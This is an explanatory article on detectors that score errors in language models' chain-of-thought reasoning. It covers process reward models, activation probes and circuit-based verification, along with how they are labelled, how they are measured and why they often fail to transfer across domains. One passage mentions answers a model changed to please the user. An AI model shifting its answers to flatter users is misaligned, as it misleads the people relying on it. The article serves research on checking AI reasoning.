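# Verifying chain-of-thought reasoning: why error detectors trained in one domain often fail in another

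## What a reasoning verifier does and how its transfer is measured

A reasoning verifier is a trained detector that scores how likely a language model's written reasoning is to be wrong, either step by step or as a whole. Language models usually work through a hard problem in writing before they answer, and this writing is called the chain of thought. One complete chain of thought is a trace, and each step in it is typically a line or a short paragraph. Developers use verifiers to choose among several traces for the same problem and to reward sound reasoning during training. They also hope to use verifiers on work that people find hard to check.

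A verifier learns from traces whose errors are already marked, and the best-known collections of such traces are solutions to mathematics problems. A verifier transfers if it works in one domain (a family of tasks with its own subject, format and typical errors) and still works in another. Several studies report that verifiers lose much of their accuracy in a new domain, while others report that they keep a good deal of it. The studies disagree partly because they differ in what they count as an error and how they score verifiers.

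### A trace with one wrong step

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, asked a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, to evaluate the expression (7 × ((5 + 9) + 7)). In outline, the model wrote:

1. Innermost parentheses: 5 + 9 = 14
2. Multiply by 7: 7 × 14 = 98
3. Add 7: 98 + 7 = 105

The correct answer is 147. Step 2 is wrong because the model should have added 7 to 14 before multiplying, even though 7 × 14 is 98. A detector that checked only the arithmetic on each line would find no error.

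The most detailed output a verifier can give is a score for every step. For example, it might give three steps probabilities of 0.97, 0.10 and 0.40 of being correct. Steps that score below a chosen threshold count as wrong, and the first of them is the verifier's candidate for the first error. In *ProcessBench*, a benchmark of 3,400 mathematics solutions, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) have verifiers give the index of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is correct.

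Judging a whole trace requires a rule for combining the step scores. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) multiplies the probabilities, which gives 0.04 in this example, while *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) takes the lowest one, 0.10. Ten steps at 0.95 each have a product of about 0.60 but a minimum of 0.95, so a product rule can give a domain lower scores just because its traces are long.

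### Process and outcome supervision

Process supervision chooses or trains on reasoning by the quality of its steps, while outcome supervision uses only the final result. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) formalizes process supervision as giving the learner a reward at each step, and outcome supervision as giving it only the total reward for the whole trace.

Outcome labels are easy to produce wherever a program can compare the answer with a known one, but a trace can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Zheng and colleagues measured how often this happens by having experts inspect solutions with correct answers. The experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of these solutions on GSM8K (grade-school word problems), 18.8% on MATH (competition problems), and 51.8% on Omni-MATH (olympiad-level problems). An outcome label is thus nearly as good as a process label on easy problems,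 but on the hardest ones a correct answer comes with sound reasoning only about half the time.

A verifier trained on outcomes can also score a wrong solution above a correct one. Wang and colleagues give an example from a Hungarian school examination, where the task was to find a term of a sequence. Their outcome-trained verifier scored a correct solution at 0.73 and a wrong one at 0.84. Their step-level verifier scored the wrong solution at 0.53 on its faulty second step and 0.38 on later steps.

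### What a verifier can read

Many verifiers read text. One kind, the process reward model (PRM), is a language model fine-tuned to read a problem and a trace and score each step. It needs only the text, so it can score traces from any model. Some simpler detectors need no training and use the probabilities that a model assigned to its own output as it wrote the trace, on the assumption that a model errs more often when it is uncertain.

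Other verifiers use a model's hidden states, the vectors of activations it computes at each layer for each token. A probe is a small classifier trained on these vectors while the model stays frozen. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, average the vectors over a reasoning step and fit a logistic regression to the result. A probe can in principle detect signs of errors that don't appear in the written reasoning.

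An attribution graph records which tokens and internal features influenced a model's output, and how strongly. To build one, researchers replace the model's MLP layers (the blocks that process each token position separately) with transcoders, which are sparser and easier to interpret, then trace the strongest influences back from the output. The classifier receives numbers that summarise the graph, such as its density and the count of active features. Zhao and colleagues call this method circuit-based reasoning verification.

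A verifier that needs the model's internals cannot work from stored, labeled text alone, so Zhao and colleagues had to generate and label new traces from the one model they studied. A probe or graph classifier of this kind is specific to that model, and its transfer to another task is separate from its transfer to another model.

### Where step labels come from

Lightman and colleagues hired labellers to mark steps as positive, negative or neutral, and collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. They admitted only labellers who matched the researchers' own answers on at least 75% of a screening set, a modest bar that suggests the work is hard. Zheng and colleagues used annotators with doctoral-level mathematics and still had trouble. They gave each solution to three experts, added up to two more if the three disagreed, and dropped the solution if no three agreed, which happened for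 about 30% of solutions. The dropped solutions were probably among the harder ones, so those left in the benchmark may be somewhat more clear-cut than the ones they are meant to represent.

A **rollout** is a continuation that a model samples from a given step onward. Wang and colleagues label each step by sampling several rollouts from it and checking their final answers. Their hard rule labels a step correct if any rollout reaches the right answer, while their soft rule uses the fraction that do. Suppose one of eight rollouts from step 2 above corrects the error and reaches 147. The hard rule then labels the faulty step correct, and the soft rule gives it 0.125. A sound step can also be labeled incorrect if the model is too weak to finish the problem.

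On 160 steps from GSM8K, the hard labels of Wang and colleagues matched human labels 86% of the time with four continuations per step. Accuracy fell with more continuations, because each one is another chance for a wrong step to lead to the right answer and be labeled correct. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) object to the method itself, because continuations estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from a given point, not whether the step just taken is correct.

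A stronger model can act as a judge, reading the problem and the steps and marking which steps are wrong. This costs less than hiring an expert, but the verifier learns to miss the errors that the judge misses. Zhang and colleagues kept only traces where a judge and rollouts agreed on where the error was, which left about 40% of the data. Zhao and colleagues found that their judge matched the human consensus on 84.1% of steps, while human annotators matched one another on 87.3%. Both figures make the labels look more reliable than they are, because two annotators who call nearly every step correct will agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.26 between the judge and the humans and 0.42 among the humans.

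**Programs and formal checkers** test a step instead of estimating whether it is right. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) draws this distinction between programmatic checks and learned PRMs. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) labels steps with Z3, an automated logic solver, and Isabelle, a theorem prover. In its example, the premises are "A implies B", "B implies C" and A. A model correctly derives B, but then derives C from B and "A implies B" when it should have used "B implies C". The solver assumes each step's premises and the opposite of its conclusion, then looks for a contradiction. It finds one for the step that derives B, so that step is valid. It finds none for the step that derives C, because B and "A implies B" can both be true while C is false, so that step fails.

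Such a label is as reliable as the checker, but the reasoning has to fit the checker's syntax, and most reasoning in ordinary language does not. Less strict programs can mislabel steps. For their arithmetic and true-or-false expressions, Zhao and colleagues asked the model to restate the simplified expression after each step and computed whether its value had changed. A wrong simplification can have the right value by luck, presumably most often when the value can only be true or false, so they kept a step only if the program and a judge gave it the same label. For GSM8K they had only the judge. When a verifier is trained on one dataset and tested on another whose labels come from a different source, some of the lost accuracy may come from the change of labels.

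### Steps after the first error

Step 3 of the example correctly adds 7 to 98 to get 105, but it uses a number that should not be there, so it is unclear whether the step counts as correct. Zheng and colleagues describe the same difficulty with a solution that finds x = 2 instead of x = 3 and then applies valid algebra to the wrong value. Zhao and colleagues found that the vast majority of conflicts among their annotators, and between annotators and the judge, were about steps after an initial mistake, so they cut every trace at its first wrong step.

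Lightman and colleagues also stop labeling at the first error, for a different reason. They wanted to compare process with outcome supervision, and labels beyond the first error would have given process supervision a larger information advantage. Other researchers keep the later steps. The annotators for *AutoPRM* (2024) looked for the first significant error, and every step after it counted as incorrect.

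These conventions change the share of steps labelled wrong. In the example, one of two steps is wrong if the trace is cut at its first error, two of three if every later step also counts as wrong, and one of three if each step is judged on its own. Cutting also puts every wrong step at the end of its trace, so a verifier could score well partly by recognising late steps.

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, object that current reasoning models often notice an earlier mistake and correct it. For each step, their verifier estimates the probability that it breaks a valid line of reasoning and the probability that it repairs a broken one. The objection matters for models that backtrack, because a verifier trained only on steps up to the first error has no examples of recovery to learn from. It matters less for the short, straight traces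 in the arithmetic example. *MPBench* (2025), a benchmark for reasoning about images and text, scores finding the first error and finding all errors as separate tasks.

### Measures of accuracy

Here, a higher score means an error is more likely, and wrong steps are the positive class, which the verifier tries to detect. At any threshold, the true positive rate is the share of wrong steps that the verifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of correct steps that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged steps that are wrong.

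AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong step gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, though many papers multiply by 100. AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold and doesn't depend on the base rate, which is the share of steps in the dataset that are wrong. This makes it the most convenient single number for comparing domains, but it can make a verifier look much better than it is in practice.

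FPR@95 more closely reflects how a verifier performs in use. It is the share of right steps that the verifier wrongly flags when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the wrong ones. Random scores would give 95%. Zhao and colleagues obtained an FPR@95 of about 37% on arithmetic, with an AUROC of 92. If 20 of 1,000 steps were wrong, a verifier with that FPR@95 would catch 19 of the errors but also flag about 363 of the 980 right steps. Its precision would be 19 / (19 + 363), or about 5%, so a person who checked every flag would find about one real error in every twenty flags. If 500 of the 1,000 steps were wrong, the same rates would give 475 true flags and 185 false ones, and precision would rise to 72% only because errors were more common.

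AUPR is the area under the curve of precision against the true positive rate. Its chance level is the base rate, which is the share b of steps that are wrong. If a verifier scores N steps at random, any threshold flags the same fraction f of the wrong steps and of the right ones. It flags fN steps in total, of which fbN are wrong, so precision is b at every threshold. The curve is therefore a flat line at height b, and the area under it is b.

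The datasets of Zhao and colleagues show why this matters. The dummy classifier in the table uses only how common errors are, and AUPR is given as a percentage.

| Dataset | Wrong steps | AUPR, dummy classifier | AUPR, circuit-based verifier | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 0.2% | 0.25 | 0.97 | 3.9 |
| Arithmetic expressions | 1.2% | 1.20 | 28.92 | 24.1 |
| GSM8K word problems | 6.6% | 6.46 | 14.3 | 2.2 |

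AUPR scores from different domains can't be compared without their base rates. The verifier's raw AUPR is almost fifteen times higher on GSM8K than on Boolean expressions, but relative to chance it does better on Boolean expressions. Its AUROC is also higher there (76, against 70 on GSM8K).

The first-error F1 of ProcessBench works on whole solutions. Let a be the share of faulty solutions in which the verifier names exactly the right step, and b the share of fully correct solutions that it passes without complaint. The score is their harmonic mean, 2ab / (a + b), which stays low unless both are high. One PRM tested by Zhang and colleagues located 4.0% of the first errors on Omni-MATH and passed 95.0% of the correct solutions. The ordinary average would be 49.5, but the F1 is 7.7, a fair grade for a detector that hardly ever detects anything. (The F1 common elsewhere in machine learning combines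 precision with the true positive rate and is a different quantity.)

Two features of this F1 score complicate its use in tests of transfer. First, it depends on a threshold. For PRMs that produce graded scores, Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on GSM8K and also applied it to the harder sets. A lower F1 on those sets may mean that the verifier no longer ranks steps well, or only that its scores have shifted. Second, F1 depends on the length of the solutions. If a verifier wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, independently, it passes 77% of correct five-step solutions but only 63% of nine-step ones. Solutions average roughly five steps on GSM8K and nine on OlympiadBench, another olympiad-level set.

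Best-of-N accuracy measures how useful a verifier is. A model samples N traces for each problem, the verifier picks the one it scores highest, and a program checks that trace's answer. Because only the answer counts, a verifier can do well while missing bad steps. Zhang and colleagues found that a PRM trained on their rollout labels beat one trained on human labels at best-of-8 (65.9% vs. 64.9%) but had a lower first-error F1 (40.1 vs. 56.5).

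### Three ways to test transfer

The simplest way to measure transfer is to train a verifier on domain A and test it on domain B, with no examples from B. This shows whether the error signature learned in A, the pattern that separates wrong steps from right ones, is also present and informative in B. The result should be compared with two baselines on B. A verifier trained on B shows how much accuracy was achievable, and a detector that needs no training shows whether the labels from A helped. It also matters what changed between A and B, because a verifier might handle one kind of change and fail under another. Kamoi and colleagues train on formal logic and proofs and test on problems in ordinary language, so the format changes even where the subject is much the same. Lightman and colleagues train on competition mathematics and test on recent examinations that include physics and chemistry.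 From GSM8K to Omni-MATH, the subject stays the same but the difficulty rises.

A different design trains a verifier on a pool of domains that includes B and then tests it on B. This shows whether one verifier can serve several domains at once or whether learning one interferes with another. A good result does not show that the domains share an error signature, because a flexible classifier may recognise which domain a step comes from and apply a separate rule for each. Such a classifier would have no rule for a domain outside the pool.

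Leaving one domain out means training on every domain except B, testing on B, and repeating this with each domain in turn. This tests whether varied training data produces a verifier that works in a domain without labelled data, and of the three designs it comes closest to supervising reasoning in a new field. The result depends on how similar B is to the training domains. If the training pool contains MATH and the domain left out is GSM8K, the verifier has already seen a lot of similar work, so success is little evidence that it would work in law or chemistry. Adding B back to the pool while holding the amount of training data fixed shows how much labels from B itself help.

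## Theory: when a trained error detector should carry over

Suppose a verifier trained on domain A has an AUROC of 0.92 there and 0.76 in domain B. Errors in B may leave a different pattern from errors in A, the verifier may have learned a shortcut that worked only in A, or it may know too little about the subject of B to judge it. A threshold that no longer fits can also make a verifier unreliable in practice, but it could not explain this drop, because AUROC does not depend on the threshold. Each of these four problems needs a different remedy.

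### Four causes of a drop

An arithmetic slip and a misread statute are both errors, but they may not produce similar patterns in a model's activations. If the patterns differ, more training data from the first domain does little to help a verifier on the second, while a verifier trained on the second domain does well there. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an extreme example from short factual answers. A probe trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, had an AUROC of 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval, a benchmark of hallucinated answers. A probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99, so the activations contained the information, but the first probe used the wrong direction in activation space.

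*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports that a direction learned from science questions raised accuracy on world history by 13.5 to 22.4 percentage points. But on HellaSwag, where the task is to complete a sentence sensibly, it lowered accuracy by 11.0 to 26.7 points compared with the model's unaided answers. That drop doesn't prove the pattern was reversed, because choosing answers at random would also do worse than the model.

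A shortcut is a feature that correlates with errors in the training data for an incidental reason. For example, if every training trace is cut at its first error, errors always come last, and a verifier that learns to flag late steps will misjudge complete traces. Balancing the training data so that position no longer predicts errors should make such a verifier worse in the training domain (A) and better in the new one (B). A subtler shortcut is the model's own judgement of its answer, which is usually correct. A probe that relies on this judgement will miss confident mistakes. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) therefore fits separate directions for actual correctness and self-judgement in one domain, then tests them in another on cases where the two conflict.

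A verifier's scores can also shift in a new domain while it still ranks steps equally well. If right steps in A score 0 on average and wrong ones 2, each with a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 1 catches 84% of wrong steps and flags 16% of right ones. If every score in B is higher by 1, the same threshold flags half of the right steps. Raising it to 2 restores the original rates, and a small labelled sample from B is enough to find the new value. AUROC is 0.92 in both domains, and a change in base rate would not affect it. It can fall, however, when computed over a mixture of domains. With equal numbers of steps from A and B, it would be 0.90 here, because some right steps from B outscore wrong steps from A.

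Missing knowledge is the hardest cause to repair. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) finds that, relative to how well they solve problems, language models verify well on school mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles. On questions that require world knowledge or specialised science, checking an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as producing it. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a verifier that worked well on graduate-level physics and chemistry fell to near chance on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields. More labels from B would help such a verifier only to the extent that they taught it the subject, but a more knowledgeable base model should help directly.

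Verifiers can fail by rejecting correct solutions as well as by missing errors. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that verifiers accept a smaller share of correct solutions as problems get harder, while the share of wrong solutions they reject shows no clear trend. Verifiers often work out their own answer for comparison, and in the hard group, 39.1% of wrongful rejections contained a mistake in that working.

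*Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. On very hard mathematics, models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. These two rates would be equal for a verifier that accepted every step, since it would be right only on the steps that were written correctly. The result therefore shows only that the models did better than the weak baseline of accepting every step.

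### A toy model

A simple geometric model quantifies these causes. It represents each step as a point in a high-dimensional space. The centre of the wrong steps is shifted from the centre of the right ones by a vector of length d, and both groups scatter around their centres with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 in every direction. A linear detector scores a step by its position along a line at angle θ to that vector.

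Along that line the two groups' mean scores differ by d·cosθ, and each group has variance 1. If one takes a random wrong step and a random right step and subtracts their scores, the difference has mean d·cosθ and variance 2. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

AUROC = Φ(d·cosθ / √2)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With d = 2, the detector scores 0.92 at 0°, 0.89 at 30°, 0.76 at 60°, 0.5 at 90° and 0.24 at 120°. Small angles lower the score only slightly, while angles beyond 90° bring it below 0.5.

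The table shows the model applied to the four causes. For the shortcut, wrong steps in A have an extra shift of length 2, perpendicular to the real one, that is absent in B. For missing knowledge, d falls from 2 to 0.5.

| Change from A to B | AUROC in A | Same detector in B | Detector trained on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error pattern turns by 60° | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Shortcut disappears | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
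| All scores rise by 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Verifier lacks the knowledge | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A verifier trained on domain B is the most informative baseline. If it also does badly on B, the error signal there is weak, and the direction learned by the verifier trained on domain A is not the main problem. To tell whether the A verifier learned a shortcut or the error pattern changed direction between domains, a researcher has to remove the suspected shortcut from A's training data and retrain.

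Real activations resemble this model in that the signal separating factual from hallucinated answers lies along the line joining the two group means. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, studied three models of about 7 billion parameters on three datasets. When they removed the activations' component along that line, detection fell from 0.93 to chance. The groups stood 1.2 to 1.6 standard deviations apart along the line, for which the formula gives AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.87, the same range they measured.

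The shifts from different datasets were nearly at right angles (cosine about 0.12), so by the formula a detector using only one dataset's shift would score about 0.55 on another. However, both kinds of answer had been written in advance and matched in pairs. In a small trial with answers a model generated itself, the direction from the paired data scored 0.477, even though the questions came from the same benchmark.

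The model's assumption that noise is equal in every direction is less realistic. In real activations the noise is much larger in some directions than in others, and a detector can perform much better by avoiding the noisy ones. This is partly why Lee and colleagues reached 0.952 with a regularised logistic regression but only 0.834 with the mean shift alone. Unequal noise also makes ordinary angles a misleading guide to transfer. In the HaluEval example, the two probes' directions had a cosine of only 0.08 in absolute value. With equal noise, the transferred probe should have scored between 0.43 and 0.57, but it scored 0.18.

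*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) gives the general formula, which replaces d·cosθ with the difference in mean scores divided by the noise along the detector's direction. The formula assumes that each group's scores are roughly Gaussian. The paper also compares directions using a cosine that gives more weight to dimensions in which the test data vary more. Across 24 datasets, this weighted cosine explained at least 93% of the variation in transfer AUROC in every condition, while the ordinary cosine explained as little as 6%. Computing the weighted cosine requires labelled data from B, so it helps to explain why transfer failed but cannot predict failure in a domain without labels.

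### Why success after pooled training is weak evidence

Suppose the error signatures of A and B have length 2 and are at right angles, so they share nothing. A detector trained on A alone scores 0.5 on B. A linear detector halfway between the two signatures is at 45° to each and scores 0.84 on both. A nonlinear detector that identifies the domain and then applies the matching rule scores 0.92 on both, the same as two separate detectors would. Neither detector's success is evidence of a common signature, and the same caution applies to the classifiers that Zhao and colleagues trained on graph features pooled from several tasks.

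Restricting the detector to a single line doesn't solve the problem if the signals are strong. With d = 4, the halfway detector scores 0.98 on both domains, and a linear detector for four domains with mutually perpendicular signals still scores 0.92 on each. It would score 0.5 on a fifth domain whose signal is perpendicular to the other four.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) report a result of this kind for Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on any of five types of true and false statements (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) worked on the other four, but scored about 0.55 on answers that the model had changed to please the user. A single linear probe trained on all the datasets did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists despite the poor transfer between pairs, and it does in the sense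 that one direction separates true from false in every dataset. But they also suggest that such a direction may be a sum of domain-specific ones, as the halfway detector is.

Poor transfer does not rule out a shared signature. Suppose every domain's signature has two equal parts, one common to all domains and one of its own. Any two signatures are then 60° apart, and a detector trained on one domain scores 0.76 on another, while a detector that used only the common part would score 0.84 on every domain. Pooling training domains brings the linear detector closer to the common part. Its score on a domain outside the pool rises to 0.79 with two training domains and 0.81 with four, approaching a limit of 0.84. If the signatures had nothing in common, that score would stay at 0.5 however many domains were pooled. Testing on a domain left out of the pool can distinguish these cases, unlike testing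 on domains inside it.

### The bound of Ben-David and colleagues

The toy model assumes a particular geometry. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that holds for any two domains. Apart from a term for finite samples, every detector h in a class H satisfies

error in B ≤ error in A + ½·divergence + λ

The ordinary in-domain test measures the source error, which is the error in A. Training on A and testing on B directly measures the error in B, which is the left side.

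The divergence term, which is half the divergence, is the largest gap, over all pairs of detectors in H, between how often the two disagree in A and how often they disagree in B. Measuring it requires no labels. It can be approximated by training a classifier to tell steps of A from steps of B. If the classifier succeeds perfectly, the term equals 1, and the bound on the error is 100% or more, which rules nothing out. Algebra and legal prose are very easy to tell apart, so the bound gives no usable number for most changes of domain that matter here. Ben-David and colleagues had the same problem with product reviews, where the estimated distance from book reviews to clothing reviews alone was well above one half. They instead used the distances to compare training domains, and found that more distant ones led to larger errors.

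The last term, λ, is the best joint error, meaning the smallest sum of errors in A and B that any single detector in H can achieve. If λ is large, no detector in the class works well in both domains. Training a detector from H on pooled data from both domains gives an upper estimate of λ, because its errors in A and B cannot add up to less than λ. In the toy example with perpendicular signatures, if half of the steps are wrong and one threshold suits both domains, λ is 0.48 for linear detectors and 0.32 for a class that can recognise the domain. The richer class has the lower λ, but its ability to recognise the domain also raises the divergence to its maximum.

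Even when λ is small, a detector trained on A may not find the solution that works in both domains. One dataset from Ying and colleagues tells the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement counts as the lie. A probe trained on this dataset scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, even though the pooled probe worked on both.

Errors are also rare in many datasets, which can make λ misleadingly small. On the arithmetic and GSM8K data of Zhao and colleagues, a verifier that calls every step correct detects no errors, yet its joint error is 0.078, the sum of the two datasets' base rates of error. λ is therefore at most 0.078. Balanced samples of correct and incorrect steps avoid this problem.

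Knowing λ requires labels from B. In *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation*, Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2017) derive a version of the bound for the average error over a distribution of classifiers. Their version also contains a term that depends on labels in the new domain, but in practice they assume this term is small and neglect it.

### VeriBound and reasoning in ordinary language

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, calculate how many labelled traces a learner needs if one of a finite set of candidate verifiers is perfect. For a million candidates, about 340 traces are enough to get an error of at most 5% with 95% confidence, provided that the test traces come from the same distribution as the training traces. They also define a stronger kind of verifier that, on most problems, accepts no faulty trace. Its guarantee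 holds even if the way the reasoning is written changes, which matters when a model keeps revising a trace until the verifier accepts it. But the guarantee assumes that the problems come from the same distribution as in training, so it does not cover a new domain.

Rahman and Alsharari (2026), in *VeriBound*, do try to cover new domains. They want to explain why a PRM trained on formally checked steps, such as the one by Kamoi and colleagues, also works on ordinary-language reasoning. Their bound is PAC-Bayesian, so it concerns the average error of PRMs drawn from a distribution Q that training produces:

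test error ≤ training error + Δ + D + 2DL + complexity terms

Δ is the share of steps that the formal checker mislabels. D is the total variation distance between the distributions of training steps and test steps, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of steps. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. L measures how sharply a PRM's output can change with its input. The complexity terms grow with the PRM's flexibility and with the distance between Q and a distribution fixed before training, and shrink as the number of training steps grows.

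The assumption of a small Δ is reasonable, because logic solvers and theorem provers rarely err on input they can process. The proof also assumes that training steps are independent draws, which is less realistic because steps from one trace share a problem and build on one another. A thousand steps from a hundred traces therefore carry less information than the formula implies. Rahman and Alsharari also assume that the checker's verdict changes smoothly with the representation of a step, but in logic one negation sign can turn a valid step into an invalid one. This doesn't affect the theorem, because the proof never uses the smoothness assumption.

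The treatment of labels is a much bigger problem. D compares only the steps, and the bound has no counterpart to λ, so it is valid only if the same step has the same label in both domains. In the arithmetic trace from the previous section, "7 × 14 = 98" was a wrong step, but in a different problem it would be right. Counting the problem and all earlier steps as part of the input would address this, but formal proofs and ordinary-language solutions would then have practically no inputs in common, so D would be close to 1 and the bound would be uninformative. A distance between learned representations might give an intermediate value, but the paper gives no method for measuring D. The transfer from formal logic to ordinary language is still an observation without a theoretical guarantee.

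Extra training steps shrink only the complexity terms in the theorem's bound, so however much data is added, the bound on test error stays at least Δ + D + 2DL above the training error. The actual test error may be much lower.

The reported numbers do not match the theorem. No term in the bound is negative, so the bound cannot be less than D. Yet Rahman and Alsharari list a bound of 0.252 for D = 0.30. Their bound also rises by only 0.084 between D = 0.05 and D = 0.30, but the theorem requires a rise of at least 0.25 if the other terms stay fixed. The close agreement they report between the bound and the measured error is therefore not evidence for the theorem.

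## Experiments on computational graphs: training on one task and testing on another

Zhao and colleagues (ICLR 2026) tested whether reasoning errors leave the same pattern inside a model across tasks. They trained their circuit-based verifier, CRV, on each of three tasks and tested it on the other two. In every case it did worse than a verifier trained on the test task, and it often did little better than chance. They concluded that error signatures are "highly domain-specific". Most of the drops in performance are too large to be explained by sampling error, but it is much less certain that they reflect differences between the errors themselves, because the datasets also differ in length, format and labelling.

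### From a reasoning step to a list of numbers

Zhao and colleagues trained a transcoder for the MLP block in each of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's 32 layers, to imitate what the block does to its input. The model represents each token as a vector of 4,096 numbers, which are hard to interpret individually. Each transcoder has 131,072 features and keeps only the 128 most active at each token. Researchers can often work out what a feature responds to, such as multiplication, and because so few are active at once, they can follow the computation from one feature to the next.

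After the model writes a step, CRV takes the ten tokens most likely to follow the step's last token, or fewer if fewer cover 95% of the probability. It traces the influences on these tokens back through the features to the words of the problem and the earlier steps. The resulting graph has up to 4,096 feature nodes, and its edges are weighted by strength of influence. CRV then prunes the graph, keeping the nodes and edges that account for 80% of the total influence on the output.

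Graphs differ in size, so CRV reduces each one to a fixed list of numbers of three kinds:

- **Global statistics** include the number of active features, the number of nodes left after pruning, and how confident the model is about the next token.
- **Node statistics** describe how active the features are, how much they influence the output, and which layers they are in.
- **Topological statistics** describe the shape of the graph, such as its density, whether it falls into separate pieces, and whether influence passes through a few hubs. They also include the shortest path from an input token to the output. Zhao and colleagues expected a long or missing path to mean that the model was ignoring part of its instructions.

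The final classifier is a set of gradient-boosted trees, which are small decision trees trained in sequence, each correcting the mistakes of the ones before it. A tree compares one number at a time with a fixed threshold, for example by checking whether the graph's density is below 0.25.

CRV requires far more computation than verifiers that use only the text or the hidden states. Training the transcoders took 32 high-end GPUs, and the method must build a separate graph for every reasoning step. Zhao and colleagues present CRV as a research tool and do not recommend it as a practical verifier.

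### The errors in the three datasets

The arithmetic problems combine single-digit integers with addition, subtraction and multiplication, and the Boolean ones combine True and False with "and", "or" and "not". Each expression has three, five, seven or ten operators. Zhao and colleagues generated 10,000 expressions at each level, except for three-operator Boolean expressions, because fewer than 10,000 exist. The third dataset consists of the model's solutions to the GSM8K test questions.

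| Dataset | Steps | Share wrong | Wrong steps (approx.) | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 126,624 | 0.2% | 250 | Program and judge agree |
| Arithmetic | 155,434 | 1.2% | 1,900 | Program and judge agree |
| GSM8K | 8,737 | 6.6% | 580 | Judge only |

A typical Boolean error resembles the arithmetic error described earlier, in which the model multiplied before it had finished the parentheses. The expression `not ((False or (True and False)) or (True or False))` evaluates to False. In its second step, the model dropped a pair of parentheses, so `not` applied only to the first half, and it got True.

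The synthetic datasets probably contain only a minority of the model's errors. The model correctly answered 94.8% of arithmetic expressions with three operators but only 52.8% of those with ten. If these rates cover all 40,000 expressions, about 9,250 traces ended in a wrong answer. Each should contain a first wrong step, yet the data include only about 1,900 wrong steps. For Boolean expressions, the same calculation gives at least 3,900 wrong answers, while the data include 250 wrong steps. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement rule tends to remove ambiguous errors. CRV was therefore trained and tested on errors that were clear enough for both the program and the judge to recognise.

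### Accuracy on the training task

When CRV was trained and tested on the same task, its AUROC (multiplied by 100, as in the rest of this section) was 75.87 on Boolean expressions, 92.47 on arithmetic and 70.17 on GSM8K. The best of ten baselines on each task reached 58.81, 76.45 and 62.55, respectively. On arithmetic and GSM8K, this was the energy score, which combines the model's raw scores for every possible next token and needs no labels.

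Even the arithmetic result is far from practical use. The arithmetic test set has about 31,000 steps, of which about 370 are wrong. A threshold that catches 95% of the wrong steps would flag about 350 of them along with 11,400 correct ones, so only 3% of the flagged steps would be wrong. On GSM8K the equivalent figure is about 8%, little better than the 6.6% a person would find by checking steps at random.

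Zhao and colleagues removed each family of features in turn on the arithmetic task. AUROC fell from 92.47 to 88.31 without the node statistics, to 89.62 without the global features and to 90.89 without the topological ones. The topological features, which describe the graph's shape, therefore added little beyond the other two families, so "structural fingerprint" is a slightly misleading name for what CRV detects, at least on arithmetic. The ablation covered only in-domain performance, so it's unknown whether one family transfers better than the others.

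A second ablation changed when the graph was built. If CRV detects a faulty computation, it should do much better with a graph built after the model has written the step than with one built before.

| When the graph was built | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 68.66 | 85.95 | 70.32 |
| After the step | 75.87 | 92.47 | 70.17 |

Waiting until the step was complete helped on the two synthetic tasks but made no difference on GSM8K. Even on arithmetic, most of the signal was available before the model had written the wrong step. The later graph was better on only five of the nine metrics that Zhao and colleagues report, although they describe a clear advantage on nearly all of them. An early signal could mean that the model was already heading for a mistake, or equally that the classifier detects situations in which mistakes are common, such as a difficult problem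 or a late stage in the solution.

The feature that best separates right from wrong steps on GSM8K points to the second explanation. Of the five features whose effect sizes Zhao and colleagues list on their conference poster, the total number of active transcoder features has the largest, at 0.855 standard deviations. Each transcoder keeps 128 features per token, or 4,096 across 32 layers, so this total is essentially a count of tokens. The plotted values run from about half a million to two million, or roughly 120 to 490 tokens, which is a plausible length for a word problem and a partial solution.

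Text length may therefore account for much of the GSM8K result. If length were normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, a difference of 0.855 standard deviations would alone give an AUROC of about 73, slightly higher than CRV's 70. Wrong steps would tend to have more text before them even if their computation looked normal, because Zhao and colleagues cut each trace at its first error.

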